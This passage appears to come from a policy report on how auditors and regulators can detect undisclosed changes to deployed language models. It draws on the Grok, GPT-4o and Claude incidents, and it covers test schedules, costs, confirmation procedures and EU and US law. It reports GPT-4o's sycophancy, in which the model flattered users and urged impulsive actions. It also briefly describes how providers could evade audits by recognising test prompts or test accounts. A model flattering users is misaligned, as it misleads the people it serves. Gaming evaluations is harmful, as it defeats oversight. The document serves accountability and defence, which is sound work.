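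In July, an update to the software around the model restored old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), staff noticed Grok's antisemitic posts the next morning and switched the bot off 16 hours after the update. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that users were already complaining that morning about a separate new instruction, which told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. xAI did not include that instruction among the three it later blamed for the posts.

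OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025. By the weekend users were complaining about excessive praise, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had recognised the problem by Sunday, about three days after the release began. It edited the system prompt that night as a stopgap and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

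Faults in Anthropic's service in August and September 2025 took weeks to find. The first sent 0.8 per cent of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Users reported worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine change to how it distributed requests among servers sent far more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and the fix reached the last platform two weeks later.

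The other two faults began on 25 or 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes dropped the most likely next token. Anthropic reversed the change that caused the second fault for the model Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. It didn't do so for Opus 3 until 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the bug.

Three changes to Claude Code followed in 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. In March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. Later that month, a bug made the assistant discard its earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour. In the four-day change in April, Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool uses, and no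 more than 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more.

Of the ten, the companies' accounts describe only the lower reasoning effort as announced to users at the time, through a dialog in Claude Code that explained it. The change still lasted 34 days. Most users kept the new default, and Anthropic reversed it after more of them objected, so the delay came from deciding what to do, not from detecting the change. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle and did not proactively announce it. It later admitted that its release notes contained too little information.

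In most of these cases, users or journalists first reported the problem. They noticed bizarre answers within a day, but faults that made some answers slightly worse lasted for weeks. Actual detection times are probably longer than these ten cases suggest, because the table cannot include changes that nobody noticed.

### Why the companies' own tests missed the problems

OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update before release, and most results looked good. Users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty, and it went ahead. Training had contributed to the problem because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also used such ratings to judge the trial, so the trial could miss sycophancy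 for the same reason.

Anthropic's standard tests missed the 2025 faults partly because Claude often reaches the right answer despite an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had encountered the faults. The symptoms differed between platforms. When complaints rose on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them to that day's routine server change. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that customers use.

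The bug in Claude Code passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic had also tested the word limits for several weeks without seeing a problem. It later removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop.

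To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in a model's score from 80 to 77 per cent, at a 5 per cent false-positive rate, a tester needs about 2,900 questions for each version. Putting the same questions to both versions can reduce that number, but a test with a few hundred questions would probably still miss the drop.

### How often to test

Suppose an auditor tests every *D* days and each test has power *p*. A change that starts at a random moment waits *D*/2 days on average for the next test. It takes 1/*p* tests on average to get the first detection, which adds 1/*p* − 1 further intervals. The mean detection lag is therefore

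*D*/2 + *D*(1/*p* − 1) = *D*(1/*p* − 1/2).

| Time between tests | Power 1.0 | Power 0.5 | Power 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 45 days | 285 days |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 10.5 days | 66.5 days |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1.5 days | 9.5 days |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours | 9.5 hours |

A daily test with a 10% chance of detecting a change on each run has a shorter mean lag than a monthly test that always detects it. The advantage is smaller in practice because more frequent tests need stricter thresholds, which lower their power. The formula also assumes that the change lasts until it is detected and that each test has an independent chance of detecting it. A test that never reaches the altered part of the system has zero power, so repeating it doesn't help.

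Many changes end before anyone catches them. If the auditor tests at random times, at an average rate of *r* tests a day, a change that lasts *L* days will meet *rpL* successful tests on average. The chance of at least one is

1 − exp(−*rpL*).

For the word limits in Claude Code, *L* is 4. At full power, one test a month gives an *rpL* of 4/30, or 0.13, and about a 12 per cent chance of catching the change. One test a day gives an *rpL* of 4 and about a 98 per cent chance. The next table applies the same calculation to other changes, again at full power.

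| Change | Duration | One test a month | One a week | One a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, July 2025 | 16 hours | 2% | 9% | 49% |
| Claude Code, word limits | 4 days | 12% | 44% | 98% |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | 15 days | 39% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Code, lower effort | 34 days | 68% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Full power is an optimistic assumption for a change that lowered one test score by 3 per cent. At half that power, daily tests would detect the word limits 86 per cent of the time.

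Infrequent tests also make it hard to date a change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through an alias. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Two tests cannot show when the reversal happened or whether it was gradual, so nobody could match it to a particular release.

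### Unpredictable timing

A provider that knows when a test will take place can avoid being caught. If the auditor always tests at 3 a.m., a provider that uses a cheaper model only at busy hours will pass every time. But completely random timing can leave long gaps. With an average of one test a day, there is a 5 per cent chance that no test will take place in the three days after any given moment.

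A simple compromise is to run one test each day at a random time. The table compares the three schedules for a change that starts at a random moment, again assuming that each test has full power.

| Schedule | Chance of catching a 16-hour change | Mean lag for a lasting change | Can the provider predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same time every day | 67% | 12 hours | Yes |
| Random time within each day | 62% | 14 hours | Only that one test is due each day |
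| Random times, averaging one a day | 49% | 24 hours | No |

The compromise slows detection only slightly, and the gap between tests is always less than two days. But if the provider learns that the day's test has already happened, it knows it won't be tested again until midnight. Adding a few extra tests at completely random times removes that certainty.

Chauvin and colleagues consider whether a provider could also store old log probabilities and return them whenever it recognises a test prompt. Storing them for every possible prompt would take too much memory, so this would work only for short prompts. Auditors could switch to longer ones, which cost more. The researchers add that such tricks could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

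### Faults that affect part of the traffic

An auditor may test at the right time and still get only normal answers, because the fault affects other people's requests. If a fault affects a share *q* of requests, the chance that *n* independent requests include at least one affected request is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If each test independently has a chance *q* of detecting a change, the number of tests, *n*, must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *q*) for a 95 per cent chance of detecting it at least once. The 2025 routing fault affected very different shares of Sonnet 4 traffic on the three platforms that carried it.

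| Platform and period | Share affected | Requests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from 5 August | 0.8% | 373 |
| Anthropic, worst hour on 31 August | 16% | 18 |
| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 1,663 |
| Google Vertex AI | Under 0.0004% | Over 740,000 |

An auditor can spread these requests over time. At 20 independent requests a day from 5 August, the total would have passed 373 on 23 August, six days before the fault began to spread.

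An auditor can encounter the fault without recognising it. If only one in five misrouted requests produced a visibly worse answer, the share of requests that could reveal the fault would fall from 0.8 to 0.16 per cent, and the auditor would need about 1,870 requests. The corrupted text was easier to recognise because software can search English answers for Thai characters. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

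The calculation does not hold if the system keeps sending a user to the same server. Anthropic's routing was "sticky": if the wrong server handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too. Hundreds of requests in one conversation may therefore provide little more evidence than a single request. In the extreme case, where every account stays on one server, an auditor with one account has a 0.8 per cent chance of meeting the fault, however many requests they send. Using 20 accounts raises the chance to 15 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent would take 373 accounts.

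Sticky routing also explains why users gave conflicting but accurate reports in August 2025, with some having repeated problems while others saw normal answers. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code during the fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Complete records from nine users picked at random would therefore have had a 96 per cent chance of including at least one such message. Asking a small panel of volunteers to share their records could work better than sending hundreds of requests from one account.

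### Covering accounts, regions and products

Companies often release changes to some users first. OpenAI tries candidate models on a small group, and Anthropic starts with small "canary" groups, so an auditor with a single account may see a change days before or after everyone else. Testing from several countries helps because requests from different places can go to different data centres and chips. The corrupted text, for example, appeared only on Anthropic's own TPU servers, not on other companies' platforms.

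Tests also need to cover each product. The three Claude Code changes did not affect Anthropic's API, so hourly tests of the API in March and April 2026 would have missed them, however sensitive the tests were. xAI's edits in May and July 2025 altered the bot that replies to posts on X, so an auditor would have had to post questions there to detect them.

Some faults appear only under particular conditions. A single prompt in a new session could not have triggered the lost-reasoning bug in Claude Code. To find it, an auditor would have had to start a programming task, wait more than an hour, resume the task, and check whether the assistant still had access to the reasoning behind its earlier edits. A schedule should therefore include a few long sessions with pauses.

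Where a provider publishes its system prompt, software can check the text for changes every few minutes at almost no cost. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the incident in May. But The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) mentions tests from April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The article suggests fine-tuning or adjusted output probabilities as possible causes, and monitoring the prompt alone would detect neither.

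### Keeping old answers for later tests

Auditors should save every answer, including those that look normal, so that they can reanalyse them later with better methods, as Olympic officials have done with athletes' stored samples. Each record should include the prompt, the full reply, the time, the account, the region, the product version and the settings. Without these details, a later investigator could not tell a change in the model from a change in the test.

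The GPT-4o update shows how an archive of model answers could help. OpenAI began adding release tests for sycophancy only after the update. Anyone who had saved answers to questions about personal decisions from before and after 24 April could have scored them for sycophancy later, even if nobody was looking for it at the time.

Outside copies also matter because the originals can disappear. Platformer reports that many of Grok's replies about South Africa were deleted during the May 2025 incident. Users and journalists saved some of the evidence in screenshots, but mostly of the strangest answers. A regular archive would also have recorded how many answers were normal.

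Dated answers are most useful alongside a dated record of the model's instructions. The Decoder, describing an analysis by *The New York Times*, reports that on 8 July 2025 Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders. By 11 July, the day it got new instructions, it dismissed the idea and said there were two. One answer from each date is weak evidence of a change, but fifty from each would show whether Grok's answers had shifted.

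The choice of prompts affects how long an archive stays useful. Border inputs work for only one endpoint and rarely keep working after the model changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* uses the same ordinary prompts for every endpoint, before and after each change, so answers from different years and companies remain comparable. An auditor can use border inputs to detect changes quickly and a fixed set of prompts to build the archive.

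Providers can reanalyse their own records too. After fixing the lost-reasoning bug, Anthropic gave the faulty code to two of its models for review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to the related code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not find it. A company that keeps every version of its code and prompts could repeat such reviews whenever a better model becomes available, and might find faults that nobody has reported.

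### The cost of a schedule

Frequent monitoring used to be expensive. DailyBench, a project by Jacob Phillips, ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day. Chauvin and colleagues report that it stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, or about $365 per model per year. In the border-input study, they put the average cost of hourly monitoring at $0.52 per endpoint per year, plus less than half a cent for setup. At that price, $5 a day would cover about 3,500 endpoints.

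The low figure applies to cheap endpoints and to changes that affect all their traffic. Looking for partial faults costs more because it takes many full answers. The log probability study used GPT-4.1 prices of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. At those prices, 20 requests a day, each with 100 tokens of input and 300 of output, would cost about $28 a year, and 373 a day would cost about $530.

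For a large provider, an auditor could combine an hourly single-token test of each endpoint with 20 full answers a day from different accounts and a few long sessions a week in each major product. An alarm from the hourly test would immediately trigger a larger set of questions, while the change was still in place. Chauvin and colleagues also see log probability tracking as a cheap first step, with more thorough tests following an alarm.

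Accounts can cost far more than tokens. If a subscription costs $20 a month, 20 accounts cost $4,800 a year for one product, excluding pay for the staff who run the sessions and read the answers. A regulator could avoid much of this expense by requiring providers to supply test accounts, but the provider would then know which accounts to treat well, so the auditor still has to pay for some ordinary accounts.

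## From an alarm to a finding: confirmation, explanation and powers to investigate

A monitoring alarm means an endpoint's answers have probably changed. Before accusing a provider of making an undisclosed change, an auditor has to establish what changed, when it changed, and whether the provider announced it anywhere. Much of this information is in the provider's records, which few outsiders can demand.

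### A procedure for confirming an alarm

The auditor should first save the responses from before and after the alarm and collect several hundred more while the altered system is still running, because the change may end within hours. If the auditor sends a hash of all these responses to an outside body the same day, anyone can later check that nobody has edited them since.

Auditors should keep this evidence for about ten years. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs investigations of AI models in the EU, gives the European Commission five years to fine a provider, counted from the end of the conduct if it was continuous. Investigative steps such as a request for documents restart this period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

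The auditor then runs a second test based on a different principle. Log probability tracking and border-input tracking both examine the first token of an answer, so a trivial change in rounding can set off both. A test that compares whole answers is a better check on either method.

If the second test confirms the alarm, the auditor searches the provider's changelog, release notes and system cards. An entry that fits both the date and the kind of change usually explains the alarm. For example, one border-input alarm matched Together AI's notice about a Mistral model.

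If there is no such entry, the auditor asks the provider for its change log covering the relevant hours. The auditor should tell the provider when the answers changed but not which prompts had the largest changes in their answers. The auditor can then check whether the provider's explanation accounts for details the provider did not know.

The next step is to recompute the stored answers on the version the provider has declared. If the provider says it added a system prompt, a trusted copy of the model with that prompt should reproduce the new answers.

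An independent reviewer should hear the provider's explanation before anyone publishes an accusation, as a medical review officer does after a positive drug test. The European Commission's rules for appointing experts offer a usable test of independence, which covers shared ownership, management and staff, as well as contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The reviewer may conclude that an undisclosed change took place, accept an innocent explanation or leave the case unresolved. Even then, the auditor can report that the answers changed between two given times and that nobody has explained why.

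### Telling the causes apart

Chauvin and colleagues did not try to identify the causes of the changes they detected. They argue that any systematic change can affect the reliability of applications and research, so providers should disclose it whatever the cause. But a regulator deciding on a sanction needs to know whether a provider replaced the model or only a graphics chip. The table lists clues that an outsider can look for, and checks that require access to the model's weights.

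| Cause | Clue from outside | Check with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware or software update | Small shifts on most prompts, same token counts | The old weights reproduce the new answers on the new chips or software |
| Tokenizer | The displayed tokens change but their probabilities do not | The old weights give the same probabilities, and only the conversion to text differs |
| System prompt | Reported prompt length changes by a fixed number of tokens on every request | The old weights reproduce the new answers once the auditor adds the new prompt |
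| Quantisation | Small shifts on most prompts, same token counts | A lower-precision copy of the old weights fits the new answers better than the original |
| Fine-tune | Larger shifts on some subjects than on others | No configuration of the old weights fits, but the new weights are close to the old ones |
| Different model | The same text may produce a different token count | Another model's weights fit the new answers best |

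The tokenizer clue comes from a real case at the provider Chutes. The other clues are less reliable. A new system prompt may be as long as the old one, and a software change can cause large shifts. Quantisation and a software update look so similar from outside that an auditor usually needs the weights to distinguish them. If a provider makes two changes on the same day, neither explanation will completely fit the new answers.

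### A hypothetical case

Suppose a host advertises an open model at 16-bit precision. On 3 March the auditor's log probability test gives a normal result at 9 a.m. and raises an alarm at 10 a.m. The second column of the table shows the causes the auditor expects for 100 such alarms, based on past cases.

The endpoint also fails the second test, the rank-based uniformity test. In earlier experiments, this test rejected an unchanged model 9.4 per cent of the time when the model ran on a different chip and 53 per cent of the time when it had a harmless system prompt. The auditor assumes that the test rejects 5 per cent of the time by chance and 90 per cent of the time when the model has 4-bit weights.

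The auditor then checks the prompt length that the endpoint reports and finds it unchanged. If 95 per cent of system prompt edits alter the length, this result nearly rules out a new prompt.

| Cause | First alarm | Also fails second test | Prompt length unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| New chips or software | 50 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| New system prompt | 20 | 10.6 | 0.5 |
| 4-bit weights | 10 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
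| Share due to 4-bit weights | 10% | 36% | 59% |

After two failed tests, a harmless system prompt was still a more likely explanation than 4-bit weights. Checking the prompt length, which takes almost no effort, then raised the probability of 4-bit weights from 36 to 59 per cent. That is high enough to justify asking the host for its records, but far too low for a public accusation.

The host's changelog has no entry for that day. On 5 March the auditor requests the internal log, and on 19 March the host replies that it upgraded its serving software but still uses 16-bit weights. The auditor has 300 answers from before the alarm and 300 from after it, each 100 tokens long and generated at temperature zero. The auditor recomputes them on three versions of the model and counts how many tokens match.

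| Trusted copy | Answers before 3 March | Answers after 10 a.m. on 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, old software | 98.6% | 94.1% |
| 16-bit, new software | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| 4-bit, new software | 94.2% | 98.4% |

The host's explanation does not fit the evidence. Of the 30,000 newer tokens, 1,680 differ from the output of the 16-bit copy running the new software, but only 480 differ from the output of the 4-bit copy. When the reviewer shows the host these figures, its engineers find that the upgrade renamed a setting, which made the servers load a 4-bit file by default.

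On 24 March the reviewer concludes that the host made an undisclosed change between 9 and 10 a.m. on 3 March, and that it was probably an accident. The alarm sounded within an hour, but the detection lag is 21 days, two-thirds of it spent waiting for the host's reply.

The auditor could resolve this case because the model's weights were public. With a closed model, the auditor could not have run the rank-based test or recomputed the answers, and would have had to rely on the host's incorrect reply.

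### What happened when researchers asked

When Chauvin and colleagues asked about suspected changes in June and July 2025, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. Silence is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because a company may ignore academics for many reasons. But an auditor who relies on voluntary answers should expect many cases to remain unresolved.

### What the EU can demand

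The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. *Article 91* of the AI Act allows the Commission to request a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance with the Act, and the provider must supply it. That information could include a change log, but only if the log helps show whether the provider has met a duty in the Act.

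The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient to assess compliance or if it is investigating a systemic risk. Under the July regulation, the Commission can ask for the weights, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider turn off logging of the Commission's tests, so that staff cannot see the questions. Even so, inspectors should repeat some tests from ordinary accounts, which the provider cannot easily single out for better treatment.

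The AI Office first used its investigatory powers in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another set went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. The Commission has not named the recipients of the first set.

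System prompts and filters come under separate rules because they belong to the AI system built around the model. The European Commission's *Article 75* gives the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the model, such as ChatGPT. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, an unofficial copy of the law, includes powers to order a company to explain its system, make it keep relevant data and inspect its premises. A company can decline a "simple request" for information, but it must comply with a formal decision. Inspections are limited to premises in the EU, so there may be little to inspect if a provider's engineers and servers are in California.

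National authorities supervise most other AI systems, probably including many run by hosts that serve other developers' open models. Most of the suspected changes in the log probability study were at endpoints serving open-weight models. The AI Office's full enforcement powers over models on the market before August 2025 start only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

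An outside researcher also has limited ways to start an inquiry. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the public complaints tool does not cover the duties of model providers. Businesses that build on a model can complain about those duties through a separate channel, and people with inside knowledge can report anonymously. A researcher who detects a secretly retrained model may therefore need such a business to file the complaint.

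### US state laws and the White House accord

California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a report before they deploy a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. An unannounced edit to a system prompt would probably not count as a substantial modification. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. The state's attorney general can sue to collect it, but members of the public cannot sue developers over violations.

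The law does not require outside audits. An earlier bill would have, but the governor vetoed it. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two newer Californian laws that create a voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors and, from 2029, a compulsory register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. In September 2026 the governor asked state agencies for recommendations on compulsory verification.

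New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. It will require large developers to publish safety protocols and will create an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

At the federal level, the main commitment is the White House accord that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed in September 2026. Each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. But the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Kumari in *US AI accord*.

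Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the auditor's task as assessing whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work. An auditor could assess these without checking that the deployed model is the one the company evaluated. The accord would be much more useful for detecting undisclosed changes if the companies added that check to the auditors' contracts. The accord would still not cover hosts such as Fireworks, Lambda and Nebius, which did not sign.

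### Terms that restrict testing, and a safe harbour

Outsiders who test a system without the provider's help may be breaking its terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers restrict benchmarking. Cohere prohibits it explicitly, even though it had the highest percentage score on their disclosure scorecard. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI more broadly prohibit using their services to compete with them. Whether these broader clauses cover an independent auditor is open to interpretation, and the uncertainty could make a university's lawyers reluctant to approve testing.

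Providers do enforce such terms. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause on competing products, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case does not show that Anthropic would treat an academic the same way.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test AI systems in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a fixed period. That period should start after the test, because advance notice would let the provider prepare. The protection should also prevent providers from closing testers' accounts, since testers can't continue without them.

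Providers are likely to object that testing could expose trade secrets, since log probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. A safe harbour could address this by covering only outputs that the provider already sells to its customers. A stronger objection concerns security, because anyone checking whether a filter still blocks dangerous questions has to send such questions, which looks the same as an attack. Harmless prompts are enough to detect many changes, so the law could protect anyone who tests with harmless prompts and let only approved auditors test with dangerous ones.

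Providers could also argue that a competitor might copy a model while pretending to audit it. A limit on volume would make this difficult. An hourly one-token test and 20 full answers a day add up to about 16,000 requests a year, a thousandth of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting. The condition about commercial aims would be harder to apply. It could exclude professional auditors, and it is unclear how it would affect academics with ties to the industry, such as the co-founder of Together AI who worked on *Model Equality Testing*.

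### Strict liability or proof of fault

Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider only if the provider broke the rules "intentionally or negligently", whereas sport applies strict liability to doping. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

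The case for strict liability is that outsiders can rarely prove intent, because the relevant emails and approvals are inside the company. Strict liability also gives providers more reason to monitor their own systems. The case against it is that a provider can't announce a bug it doesn't know about. For example, fining Anthropic for not announcing its 2025 routing fault on the first day would have punished it for something it could not have done.

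A reasonable compromise is to apply strict liability to record-keeping and require fault for fines. A provider would have to log every deliberate change within a fixed period, whatever the reason, and announce an accidental one promptly after discovering it. If it missed the deadline, it would have to correct the record even if nobody had proved intent. To impose a fine, the regulator would have to prove negligence or intent, for example by showing that managers had ignored repeated alarms. A statistical alarm alone should not trigger either consequence, since honest providers can fail the same test repeatedly.

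The host in the hypothetical case changed the model by accident. If new tests show that the 4-bit model is as safe and accurate as the original, the host should publish a dated correction, tell its customers and pay for the tests. A fine would be excessive for a first mistake, and might make other hosts less willing to open their logs. The AI Act allows for this leniency, because the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of an infringement when it sets a fine.

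If the host had switched to 4-bit weights deliberately to save money, a correction would not be enough. Suppose the switch saved €200,000 and regulators detected 40 per cent of such cases. Any penalty below €500,000 would then leave a dishonest host better off on average, even if the change harmed nobody.
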